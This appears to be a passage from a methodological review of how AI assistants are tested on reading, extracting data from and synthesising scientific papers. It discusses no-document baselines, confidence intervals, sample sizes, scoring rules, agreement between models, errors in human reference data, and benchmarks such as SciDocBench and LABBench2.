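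Each level needs its own baseline, because the share of questions that a model can answer without the source text may vary greatly between levels. *OenoBench* (2026), a test of wine knowledge, has four difficulty levels and flags the questions that models can solve without the source text. From the lowest level to the highest, the flagged shares are 98%, 37%, 70% and 12%. At the highest level, models scored about 26 points more on the flagged questions than on the rest. Differences in raw scores between levels would therefore partly reflect how many questions needed no reading.

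The problem is older than chatbots. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) scrambled the passages in several reading tests so that only the questions carried information. Across the 20 tasks of one test, bAbI, question-only accuracy ranged from 10% to 91%, and on the task with 91% the full model scored only 93%. On SQuAD, where models must pick out a span of text from the passage, the question-only F1 was 4, compared with 79 with the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommended reporting such baselines for every new test, and suspected that researchers leave them out because unflattering ones make a paper harder to publish.

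For questions about scientific papers, the baseline score without the papers can be low or high. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) used 91 narrow factual questions whose answers are not in the abstract. GPT-5.4 got only 17.6% of them right without documents, so a high score on this test would have to come mostly from the papers. *LitTraceQA* (2026) has 4,978 questions, most of which require two or more papers. For 38% of the questions, at least one of the models tested without the papers answered correctly, though any single model's score may be lower. Models can therefore sometimes answer without the papers even when a question is meant to require several.

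Models may be especially likely to answer synthesis questions from memory, since they train on published reviews that state the conclusions. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned Cochrane reviews into 16,501 questions with three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) and asked eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 to answer from memory. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the verdicts, were between 37 and 46. Guessing evenly would give about 32, so the models remembered a little. A model may also recall an outdated verdict, since 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once had changed verdict at some point.

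A baseline also depends on whether the model may abstain. *RECON* (2026) told three models to abstain unless confident, then removed the 190 of 1,604 questions that at least two of them still answered correctly. GPT-5.4 answered every question in the EMBL test, while the Ottawa chatbot refused half the time, so the chatbot's 34% probably understates what it could have scored by guessing. It would be better to run the baseline twice, once with abstention allowed, to see which questions the model answers with confidence, and once with a forced answer, to see how many marks it can get from the questions alone.

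Even a good baseline can't show where a particular answer came from. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the same question under four conditions: no evidence, the full text, whatever the search retrieves, and only the relevant passage. The Ottawa study included the first and third. Adding the fourth would have shown whether failures on the comparison questions came from search or reasoning.

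### What ten answers can establish

Ten questions are enough for one unsurprising conclusion, that access to the collection helped with questions about it. The published marks imply that each system with documents beat the chatbot on at least eight of the ten questions and tied on one. If documents made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur only about 4% of the time.

The other conclusions are weaker. Systems succeeded at retrieval either 0% or 100% of the time, which Ngo and Rahgozar describe as all or nothing, but they recorded retrieval as yes or no, and the chatbot had nothing to search. The system with causal diagrams scored one mark higher than LightRAG, but its answers were two to three times as long, and the paper recommends LightRAG for routine questions.

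Scores from a small number of questions are most misleading when they are perfect. The usual standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is zero when every answer is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this general approach for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it fails on tests with few questions. Two correct answers out of two give a standard error of zero, but they don't prove that a system is never wrong.

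An exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, asks a different question: how low could the true success rate be before a perfect score became too surprising? If the true rate is $L$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $L^n$. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% in each direction, so the lower limit solves

$$L^n = 0.025, \qquad L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

$L$ is 16% for two out of two and 29% for three out of three. These figures count each answer as either right or wrong. That ignores partial marks, but there were none at the two levels where the systems with documents scored 100%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 34% and 44%. Those figures are higher but still too low to justify buying an assistant.

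Pooling the six single-paper questions would raise the exact lower limit to 54% if the questions were independent, but they are not fully independent. Three concern telerehabilitation and two concern VIVIFRAIL, so the six seem to draw on about three studies. An assistant that finds the telerehabilitation abstract once can more easily answer all three questions about it, which span two levels. If the six counted as only three independent questions, the limit would return to 29%. Miller found that allowing for questions that share a text tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another.

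By the same calculation, a system with no fabrications in ten answers could have a true fabrication rate as high as 31%. A system that fabricated something in one answer out of ten would produce ten answers without a fabrication 35% of the time. The chatbot's single fabrication is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the data can't distinguish its rate from that of the other two systems. Ngo and Rahgozar nevertheless conclude that grounding answers in retrieved evidence eliminates hallucinations. It may well reduce them, but the difference between one fabrication and none is too small to show that.

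Surgeons face this problem when they report an operation with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after $n$ cases without an event, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. To show that an assistant fabricates in fewer than 1% of answers, a tester therefore needs about 300 answers with no fabrications, and more if even one appears.

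### How many questions a level needs

Comparing two scores takes more questions than many test builders seem to expect. Suppose one assistant is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each assistant answers its own separate sample, the number of questions per assistant is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

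The term in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, which gives about 140 questions per assistant for one level. Four levels need about 560.

Comparing the two assistants usually takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because a hard question then lowers both scores. McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE* describes in a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, uses only the questions that exactly one assistant gets right, because the others don't show which is better. In Miller's sample-size formula for paired scores, the bracket becomes $d - (p_A - p_B)^2$, where $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one assistant gets right.

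With scores of 95% and 85%, $d$ can't be below 10%. It is 10% if the weaker assistant is never right where the stronger one is wrong, and the tester then needs about 70 questions. If their errors are unrelated, $d$ is 18.5% and the tester no longer saves any questions. For real assistants, $d$ is probably in between, since they tend to get the same questions wrong. Two assistants with the same search engine, like the pair from Ottawa, should share more errors than most.

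Pairing doesn't help test whether one assistant is worse at synthesis than at extraction, which is the comparison that matters most for level scores. The levels contain different questions, so the samples are separate, and distinguishing a score of 95% from 85% takes about 140 questions at each level. The matched pairs of synthesis and extraction items from the previous section could reduce that number.

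Ngo and Rahgozar acknowledge most of these limits: the small question set, the single subject, the subjective marking with no check of agreement between assessors, the modest collection, and the single run per question, which leaves consistency unmeasured. They propose a test of 200 questions across all six of their levels and want to extend the work to fields such as cancer and heart disease.

Spreading 200 questions evenly would give 33 per level. A perfect score on 33 puts the lower limit at 89%, up from 16%, but comparing two levels would reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points, such as 95% against 70%. If the aim is to learn whether synthesis is less reliable than extraction, it would be better to use all 200 questions on those two levels. With 100 at each, the test could distinguish 95% from about 83%.

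## Comparison with human readers: facts and judgements taken from one paper

A finished systematic review already contains most of the material needed to test extraction. The reviewers have read every included paper and filled in a table with one row per paper and one column per field, such as country or sample size. An experimenter can give a model the same papers and field definitions, ask it to fill in the same table, and compare the two tables cell by cell. A review of 91 papers with 22 fields provides 2,002 items, compared with ten in the Ottawa study.

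That number overstates the evidence, because all the items in a column share one definition and one answer format. An ambiguous definition can cause 91 errors at once. The strength of a finding that models struggle with "complex fields" therefore depends mainly on how many complex fields there were, which is often fewer than ten.

### Four models and 91 papers on brain imaging

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) used this design on 2025 papers about AI for brain imaging. In February 2026 they asked four models to extract 22 fields from each paper. Each model received the full text in a single request, with definitions of the fields and lists of allowed categories, but no figures or worked examples. The team left the models' extended reasoning modes off. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since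 released newer models.

The reference answers came from the team's earlier review, where three reviewers had agreed on each entry. Two reviewers then rechecked every field against the papers, and a third settled their disagreements.

The team divided the fields into three tiers. The seven low-complexity fields have fixed categories and need little interpretation. The eight medium-complexity fields mostly require finding a name or a category in the text. The seven high-complexity fields require clinical inference, expert judgement or information from several sections of the paper. The team scored answers by exact match after standardising common abbreviations and number formats.

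| Model | Low | Medium | High | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 89.3% | 63.3% | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Sonar Pro | 88.9% | 54.9% | 12.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.9% | 52.3% | 8.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 89.6% | 47.0% | 2.7% | 46.5% |

Sulaimanov and colleagues conclude that models can handle the low tier largely on their own, while the high tier still needs experts. They also warn that exact match understates what the models understood, and the scores for individual fields suggest that the gap is large.

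### How much of the fall comes from scoring

| Field | Tier | Type of answer | Exact match, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Low | Number | 98.9–100% |
| Study design | Low | Fixed categories | 83.5–91.2% |
| Journal | Medium | Name | 28.6–34.1% |
| Risk of data leakage | Medium | Fixed categories | 26.4–81.3% |
| Sample size | High | Number | 4.4–57.1% |
| Clear account of how the data were split | High | Yes or no | 3.3–31.9% |
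| Model architecture | High | Free text | 1.1–5.5% |
| Type of validation | High | Internal or external | 1.1–3.3% |
| Main performance result | High | Number and text | 0% |

The models scored only around 30% on copying a journal's name, one of the simplest extraction tasks. Their answers closely matched one another, so they probably gave the right journal in a different form from the reference answer, such as a full title instead of an abbreviation.

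Every model scored 0% on the main performance result. When reviewers compared meanings instead, they found that the models had given the right result for 89.0% to 97.8% of the papers, depending on the model. Those answers gave a decimal where the reference had a percentage, listed several values where it had one, or added a few words of context. This field makes up a seventh of the high tier, so crediting those answers would by itself raise every model's high-tier score by 13 or 14 points.

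Free-text answers can't explain all the low scores. Whether a paper clearly describes how it split its data into training and test sets is a yes/no question, so tossing a coin would score about 50%, but the best model scored 31.9%. A score that far below chance suggests that the models and the experts used different labels or different standards of clarity, and the published results don't show which.

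Some low-tier fields are also easy to guess. Every paper in the collection came out in 2025, so a program that always answered "2025" would get nearly all the publication years right. Several other fields are yes/no questions, so correcting for guessing would lower the scores.

The tiers also do not correspond neatly to the levels of evidence task. Sample size is in the high tier, although reporting it is factual extraction, which is harder when papers give several candidate numbers. Assessing the risk of data leakage (test data influencing a model's training) requires judgement but is in the medium tier. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right about this risk 81.3% of the time, far more often than it matched the reference on the journal's name.

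*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, August 2026), a companion study by the same group, rescored the same answers. Three reviewers gave credit for abbreviations, synonyms and small differences in wording, but not for answers that changed a category or an interpretation. Accuracy across all fields rose to between 80.5% and 83.4%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from ten points to three, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved from third place to first.

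These totals set a minimum score for the high tier. Claude Opus 4.5 got 1,670 of the 2,002 items right when answers were scored by meaning. The low and medium tiers contain 1,365 items, so even if it got all of those right, it must have got at least 305 of the 637 high-tier items right, or 48%.

| Model | All fields, exact | All fields, by meaning | High tier, exact | High tier, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
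| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 83.4% | 8.5% | At least 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.4% | 82.3% | 15.5% | At least 44% |
| Sonar Pro | 52.1% | 80.5% | 12.2% | At least 39% |
| GPT 5.2 | 46.5% | 80.5% | 2.7% | At least 39% |

With exact matching, scores in the high tier were 74 to 87 points lower than in the low tier. When answers are scored by meaning, the gap can be at most 52 to 61 points. The exact-match rule therefore produced at least a fifth of the gap for Sonar Pro and more than a third for Claude Opus 4.5. The rule's real share is probably larger, since the calculation assumes perfect scores in the other two tiers.

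It is unclear how much of a fall remains after rescoring, and the totals alone are consistent with almost none. Sanlier and colleagues report that rescoring helped least with high-complexity methodological fields, which suggests that those fields really are harder. But rescoring can't have helped the high tier as a whole least, because that tier must have gained at least 27 points, while the low tier could have gained at most 11.

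A better scoring rule would separate the ways an answer can fail to match, so that a missing entry and an oddly worded one don't count as the same error. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) does this in three steps. It checks whether the model detected that a paper contains a given type of data, then whether the model extracted the right number of entries, and finally, after pairing each entry with its closest match, whether the entries agree with the experts'.

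### Why other studies report higher scores

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) also tested two of the four models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and marked answers by meaning from the start. With reasoning on, each model extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children and got about 85% of the 384 fields fully correct. That is close to their scores by meaning on the brain-imaging papers (80.5% and 82.3%) and far above their exact-match scores there. The remaining difference could come from the reasoning mode, the subject or the marking, since the doctor who graded the answers had also checked the reference answers and could see what each model had written.

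A different metric can even reverse the pattern. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. GPT-5 scored 85.0% on free-text fields, 84.0% on single-choice fields and 66.0% on fields where several options could apply. In the brain-imaging study, free text had some of the lowest scores.

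Cinar and colleagues used a different formula for each kind of field, and they caution against comparing the results directly. For fields with several options they used the Jaccard index, the number of items in both answers divided by the number in either. For free text they used the overlap coefficient, which divides by the length of the shorter answer:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

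If the reviewers recorded calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis, and the model gave only the first two, the Jaccard index would be 2/3. The overlap coefficient would be 2/2, so the omission does not lower the overlap score. A field that both the reviewers and the model left blank also scored 100%.

Oami, Okada and colleagues similarly applied different standards to different fields. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), they tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. They counted a background description as free of error if roughly 80% of its content was right, whereas an outcome had to have no wrong numbers. By these standards, 81.6% to 92.4% of background descriptions were free of error, compared with 27.8% to 80.7% of outcome numbers, such as deaths.

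The lowest outcome score, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, was mostly due to missing values. The score rose from 27.8% to 63.0% when the model was prompted to review and improve its answer, so the model could evidently find many of the values it had first left out.

Results depend on the choice of fields as much as on the scoring. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on ten randomised trials. It got 94.8% of 1,873 items right, a higher overall score than any of the four newer models got on the brain-imaging papers. The items included many that trial reports state plainly, such as the treatment, the unit of measurement and the number of people randomised.

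The errors were concentrated in a few fields, so the average of 94.8% is a poor guide to accuracy in those fields. Claude 2 gave the right number of people assessed for eligibility in 4 of 22 cases, and the right number excluded before randomisation in 2 of 22. It was right about losses to follow-up 59% of the time. Readers sometimes have to work out these counts from other numbers, and the counts matter to a reviewer. In the invented Trial C from the start, an assistant that missed the dropouts would also miss the reason to distrust the result.

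A perfect score may mean the fields were very easy to fill in. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place. All seven could be filled in from the abstract, and none required an effect size or other quantitative result.

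*Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction* (Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of explicit and interpretive fields, though a small one. In early 2024, GPT-4 was given ten papers on COVID-19 models. Three fields covered explicit facts: the location, the type of model and the interventions studied. The other three covered how each COVID-19 model handled human behaviour, such as compliance with health measures, and each answer had to be one of six categories. GPT-4 got 28 of 30 explicit items right and 15 of 30 interpretive ones. Free-text wording can't explain the low interpretive score, because those answers were single categories.

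The size of that gap is uncertain because the test used only ten papers. The team also tried up to seven versions of each prompt on the same papers, which would tend to raise the final scores. The experts found the interpretive fields harder too. Two researchers working independently disagreed on 11 of those 30 items, compared with 6 of the explicit ones.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, also found that scores fell, in a much larger test of 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best score, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.97 for publication year but only 0.37 for the computational approach. For evaluation results and limitations, a model judge compared the meaning of the answers with what researchers had recorded. No model recovered more than 30% of the recorded results or 25% of the limitations, though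 some were precise about the few they listed.

Those low figures reflect incomplete answers more than false ones. The task is also stricter than extracting a year, which is a single fact, because a paper may have a dozen limitations. Still, a reviewer could receive a plausible list of limitations that omits three quarters of them.

*An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, published in November 2026, found no fall in acceptance from extracted facts to judgements. In a sample of 25 reviews, human reviewers accepted 92.8% of the 1,075 fields the AI extracted and 96.6% of the 384 judgements it made with AMSTAR 2, a checklist for the quality of systematic reviews. The reviewers seem to have checked the AI's answers instead of first recording their own, and it is easier to accept a defensible judgement than to reach the same one independently.

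Numbers stated explicitly in a paper still need checking when newer models extract them. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro extracting subgroup results from one cancer trial in a single pass. Of 12 rows, eight contained an error and two were missing. The same model got the whole table right when it worked in several steps with controlled searches of the text. This single example was chosen to show the benefit of those steps, but it does show that a low score can come from the procedure as well as the model. In *ReviewPilot*, a system from October 2026, human checkers still had to correct participant counts.

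Based on these studies, the difference between explicit and interpretive fields is likely real, but probably much smaller than the drop from 90% to under 16% in the brain-imaging study.

### Does agreement between models signal a correct answer?

A reviewer might reasonably trust an answer more if several models give it. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of earlier work, reports 94% accuracy when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. Sanlier and colleagues tested this idea with the four models from the brain-imaging study, excluding eight items that all four had marked as not reported.

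| Agreement | Items | Right by exact match | Right by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three of four | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two, with the others different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Unanimous answers were clearly more reliable. Below that, agreement between three models was hardly better than agreement between two once the reviewers compared meanings.

Unanimity was a weaker sign of a correct answer in the harder tiers. Unanimous answers were right by exact match 96.6% of the time in the low tier, 73.2% in the medium tier and 38.1% in the high tier. The high-tier figure is based on only 21 items, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 21% to 59%. The medium-tier figure includes journal names, where the models could agree on the right journal and still be marked wrong.

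Like exact match, the measure of agreement is too sensitive to wording. Sanlier and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if they were identical after clean-up, so four correct descriptions in different words counted as complete disagreement. Of the 345 items with four different answers, 96.2% had at least one answer that was right by meaning, though a reviewer would still have to work out which were right.

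Models also tend to make the same mistakes. All four gave the same wrong answer on 43 of the 1,994 items. If they had made errors independently, at the rates found when scoring by meaning, all four would have been wrong together on only about two items, even counting cases where their wrong answers differed. In the surgical study, GPT-5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer on 56 fields, and Gemini 3 Pro also failed on 45 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been eight or nine fields.

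This overlap limits the benefit of adding a second model. Vivekanantha and colleagues say that at least one of their two models was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 339 of 384 fields, or 88%. That is only about three points more than either model achieved alone.

Models may agree with one another and differ from the reference because they share mistakes, but Cinar and colleagues suggest that high agreement combined with low accuracy may also point to errors in the human data. That is plausible, although both of their models came from OpenAI and could easily make the same mistakes. The only way to tell is to check the answers against the original paper.

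### Errors in the human reference

Estimates of human error depend heavily on what counts as an error and whether errors are counted per item or per review. Tahmasebi and colleagues' figure of about 15% of items is in the middle of the range. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a rate of about 30% for a single reader when any small discrepancy counts. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites an audit of 201 reviews of adverse events that found errors in 17% of 10,386 cases. According to Sanlier and colleagues, the same audit found at least one error in 85.1% of the reviews, so a low error rate per item can still leave few reviews free of errors.

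Some of these "errors" are defensible choices. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison of three reviews of the same eight studies, in which the extracted data differed from the reference in 8% to 42% of cases. The original paper, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, distinguishes errors from differences in which data the reviewers selected. For Trial B, one reviewer might record the 260 people randomised and another the 256 who took the final test. Both numbers are correct, and the field definition should have specified which one to use.

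Most extraction errors don't change a review's conclusion, but some change the pooled estimate. In one replication of 27 meta-analyses, 63% had an error in at least one of the two trials checked, and 70% of those also had an error in the pooled estimate. In a separate check of 42 reviews, half contained errors, but none of the errors affected the conclusions.

Errors in the reference limit the score an AI model can get. Suppose a model reads 95% of fields correctly and the reference is right on 90%. If their errors are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, the model will match the reference on 85.5% of fields (0.95 × 0.90). Even a perfect reader would score only 90%. If two models score 86% and 88% on such a test, the difference could easily come from mistakes in the reference.

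The usual safeguard is double extraction, in which two people fill in the table independently and a third settles their disagreements. The case study reports that earlier work found only a small reduction in errors from this, perhaps because both readers misread the same ambiguous sentence. If each reader made unrelated errors on 15% of fields, both would be wrong on only about 2%. Evidence on whether experienced reviewers make fewer errors is mixed.

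Double extraction also shows roughly how well one person would do on the same test. In the COVID-19 simulation review, pairs of reviewers agreed on 74% of fields on average. If their agreed answers were right and the third reviewer always chose one of their two answers when they disagreed, a single reader would have matched the final table about 87% of the time (74% plus half of the remaining 26%). GPT-5's average score was 81.7%. This comparison is rough because the model could earn partial credit, but it is fairer than comparing GPT-5 with 100%. Sulaimanov and colleagues didn't record how often their reviewers disagreed, so no such estimate is possible for the brain-imaging papers.

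Sometimes the model is right and the reference is wrong. Mahmoudi and colleagues rechecked the papers wherever GPT-4 consistently disagreed with their coding, and found four such cases among 60 items, all in the explicit fields. Oami and colleagues also corrected mistakes in their reference. Correcting the reference is better than marking correct answers wrong, but it introduces bias if the testers recheck only the disagreements.

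Suppose the reference is wrong on 100 of 1,000 fields. The model is right on 80 of these, repeats the reference's mistake on 15 and makes a different mistake on 5. Rechecking every disagreement corrects 85 reference answers and gives the model 80 more marks. Nobody rechecks the 15 shared mistakes, which still count as correct, so the final score is 1.5 percentage points too high.

Testers can estimate that bias by also rechecking a random sample of the fields on which the model and the reference agree. The checkers should not know which answer came from the model. Testers should then recalculate every model's score with the corrected reference. Reporting the scores before and after the corrections would also help.

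### From filling in fields to explaining a paper

Most extraction fields cover only a small part of what it takes to understand a paper. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tests comprehension of single papers more broadly, using questions that came up in peer review. On the website OpenReview, reviewers comment publicly on computer science papers and the authors reply. The team used language models to split these exchanges into question-answer pairs and rewrite them. For the validation and test sets, human annotators then corrected the pairs and checked that the final version of each paper contained the answer. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers from 2024.

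| Category | Share of questions | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Concept understanding | 4% | What a term, formula or figure means |
| Method disambiguation | 9% | What exactly the authors did, where a reader could misunderstand |
| Method mechanics | 10% | How a part of the method works |
| Motivation analysis | 6% | Why the authors chose an approach |
| Method comparison | 12% | How the method differs from others |
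| Experimental exposition | 13% | What the results are, including calculations from them |
| Experimental setup | 7% | How the authors ran the experiment |
| Experimental analysis | 14% | Why the results came out as they did |
| Claim verification | 25% | Whether a statement is true or false |

For the eight open-ended categories, two model judges rate each answer for correctness, completeness and conciseness. The main score is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, like the F1 score but based on ratings instead of matching words. A second score, called informativeness, multiplies the main score by conciseness. These are the results for four models given the papers as text:

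| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Main score | Conciseness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 32.5 |

Models generally did better on concepts and on clarifying methods than on explaining experimental results. This is some evidence that interpretation is harder even when the scoring rule stays the same. In one published error, Claude Sonnet 4 missed a paper's comprehensive comparison of a method with two other safety techniques, and replied that the paper had not made one.

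Informativeness is a poor measure of comprehension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is within a point of GPT-5.2 on the main score but 15 points behind on informativeness, because its answers averaged 3,925 characters, while the instructions set a limit of 3,000 and the reference answers averaged 830. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their questions, it learned to write shorter answers but not to understand the papers any better. Its informativeness rose from 17.0 to 27.6, while its main score stayed at about 35.

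The top of the ranking also needs some caution, because GPT-5 helped to mark its own answers. The two judges were GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the models that agreed best with human assessors. Their ranking of the models correlated strongly with the human ranking (about 0.92), but they were less reliable on single answers. When people preferred one of two answers, the judges' scores reflected that preference only moderately well (0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

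The models' training data may have included some of these papers or public discussions of them. Chen and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain much of the models' performance, since newer models don't consistently beat older ones. Testing the models on the same questions without the papers would check this more directly, especially for the true/false questions.

Using the authors' own replies avoids much of the uncertainty about what a paper means, but authors write these replies to persuade reviewers. If a reviewer asked whether the dropouts in Trial C had biased its result, the authors might answer that the two groups were similar at the start, and a test built from that exchange would count the answer as correct. A high score on such questions shows that a model can explain a paper as its authors would, which is useful to a reader, but not that it can judge whether the authors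 are right.

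## Controlled experiments: changing how sources are supplied and how many facts must be joined

Most of the studies so far compare scores on different questions, so a low score could come from any difference between the questions. Several tests from 2026 avoid this problem by keeping the question the same and changing one thing about the task, such as whether the assistant receives the right figure, the whole paper or nothing. Others change how many facts an answer must combine, although none of them varies facts, papers and length as independently as the grid of injury questions described earlier.

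### A figure alone, a whole paper or no paper

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, including 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables in published papers. The assistant gets each of these questions in three modes. In image mode, it receives a picture of the figure or table. In paper mode, it receives a PDF of the whole paper and must find the figure or table. In retrieval mode, it receives only the question and must find the paper too. The question writers, who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related field, had to make sure that each question could be answered only from the figure, not from the main text.

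Edison Scientific, the company behind the test, publishes the best score in each mode on its *LABBench2* leaderboard. The leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it lists.

| | Image | Whole paper | No paper supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Tables | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

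The figure scores are easier to interpret because the same model, GPT-5.2, led in every mode, though possibly with different settings. It correctly answered 67 of the 101 questions when given the image, 65 when given the whole paper and 43 when it had to find the paper. Reading the figure was the largest problem, since the model got 34 questions wrong even when given the right image. It missed only two more when it had to locate the figure in the paper, a difference that could easily be chance, and another 22 when it had to find the paper.

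For tables, a different model had the best score in each of the three modes, so the drops between those scores don't measure any one model's loss. They do give minimum losses, because no model can have scored above the best in a mode. Claude Opus 4.5, which led with the image, must have lost at least 7 points with the whole paper, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led with the whole paper, must have lost at least 18 with no paper.

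The last step probably measures more than searching. An assistant may find the right paper but see only its text, without the figures. The best score on questions about the text of papers that the assistant had to find was 85.1%. If an assistant found the right paper 85% of the time and read figures correctly 64% of the time, it would score about 55% in retrieval mode, well above the actual 42.6%. The best score on questions about supplementary files was only 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues similarly conclude that models can find papers fairly reliably but have trouble accessing their contents. A fourth mode, in which the assistant receives a link to the right paper, would separate failures to find a paper from failures to access its contents.

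In retrieval mode, the tester can also switch off the search tools to get a baseline without documents. Laurent and colleagues ran the models both with and without tools.

Their comparison with an older version of the test is much harder to interpret. Scores were 26 to 46 points lower on the new version, but it has new questions, open answers instead of multiple choice, and often less help with the sources. Any of these changes could account for much of the drop.

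### Page images or extracted text

In SciDocBench, the September 2026 test described at the start, Wu and colleagues varied only the language of the question and the format of the papers (page images, or extracted text with the figures and tables in place). The reference answer and scoring rule stayed the same, so any difference in scores between versions must come from the language, the format or ordinary variation between runs.

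On average, the 13 models scored 2.0 points higher with page images and 0.7 points higher in English. These averages are small because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. The table shows the format scores for five of the models, averaged over the two languages.

| Model | Page images | Extracted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.2 | 61.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2 | 60.8 | +0.4 |
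| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 59.4 | 60.3 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.9 | 45.9 | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.1 | 54.1 | −7.0 |

Kimi K2.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna when the models are given page images, but about eight points lower when they are given extracted text. For these two models, the effect of format is larger than most of the differences that people use such rankings to find.

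Extracted text may work better for longer documents. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test from Wuhan University and Microsoft, uses professional documents such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, with a median of 211 pages per question. All five models tested in both formats scored higher with extracted text than with page images, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. Hundreds of page images take up much of a model's input, which could explain why the result differs from SciDocBench, where the papers are much shorter. The formats also differ slightly, since the extracted text in SciDocBench comes with the original figures.

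### Scores by type of task

SciDocBench divides its questions into seven groups. The number of questions in each is worth knowing before comparing the scores.

| Type of task | Questions | Claude Opus 5 | Best model | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and interpreting parts of a paper | 41 | 61.4 | 61.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.5 |
| Extracting structured information | 23 | 55.5 | 57.1 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 51.2 |
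| Checking claims against evidence | 27 | 74.5 | 78.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62.7 |
| Combining several papers | 17 | 62.8 | 63.0 (Qwen3.8-Max) | 54.3 |
| Rebuilding data, figures or code | 10 | 59.7 | 69.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.1 |
| Matching a paper with its code | 4 | 51.8 | 70.3 (Kimi K2.5) | 55.9 |
| Tracing where a dataset came from | 2 | 43.8 | 71.9 (Qwen3.7-Plus) | 53.6 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest overall score, 62.6. It seems weak at tracing datasets, but that group has only two questions, and the four versions of each are not independent.

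The average score for combining papers was about three points higher than for extraction and eight points higher than for finding things within a paper. This is partly because extraction here is more demanding than copying out a sample size. It may require listing every symbol in a paper with its definition and first appearance, or giving the steps by which one equation leads to another.

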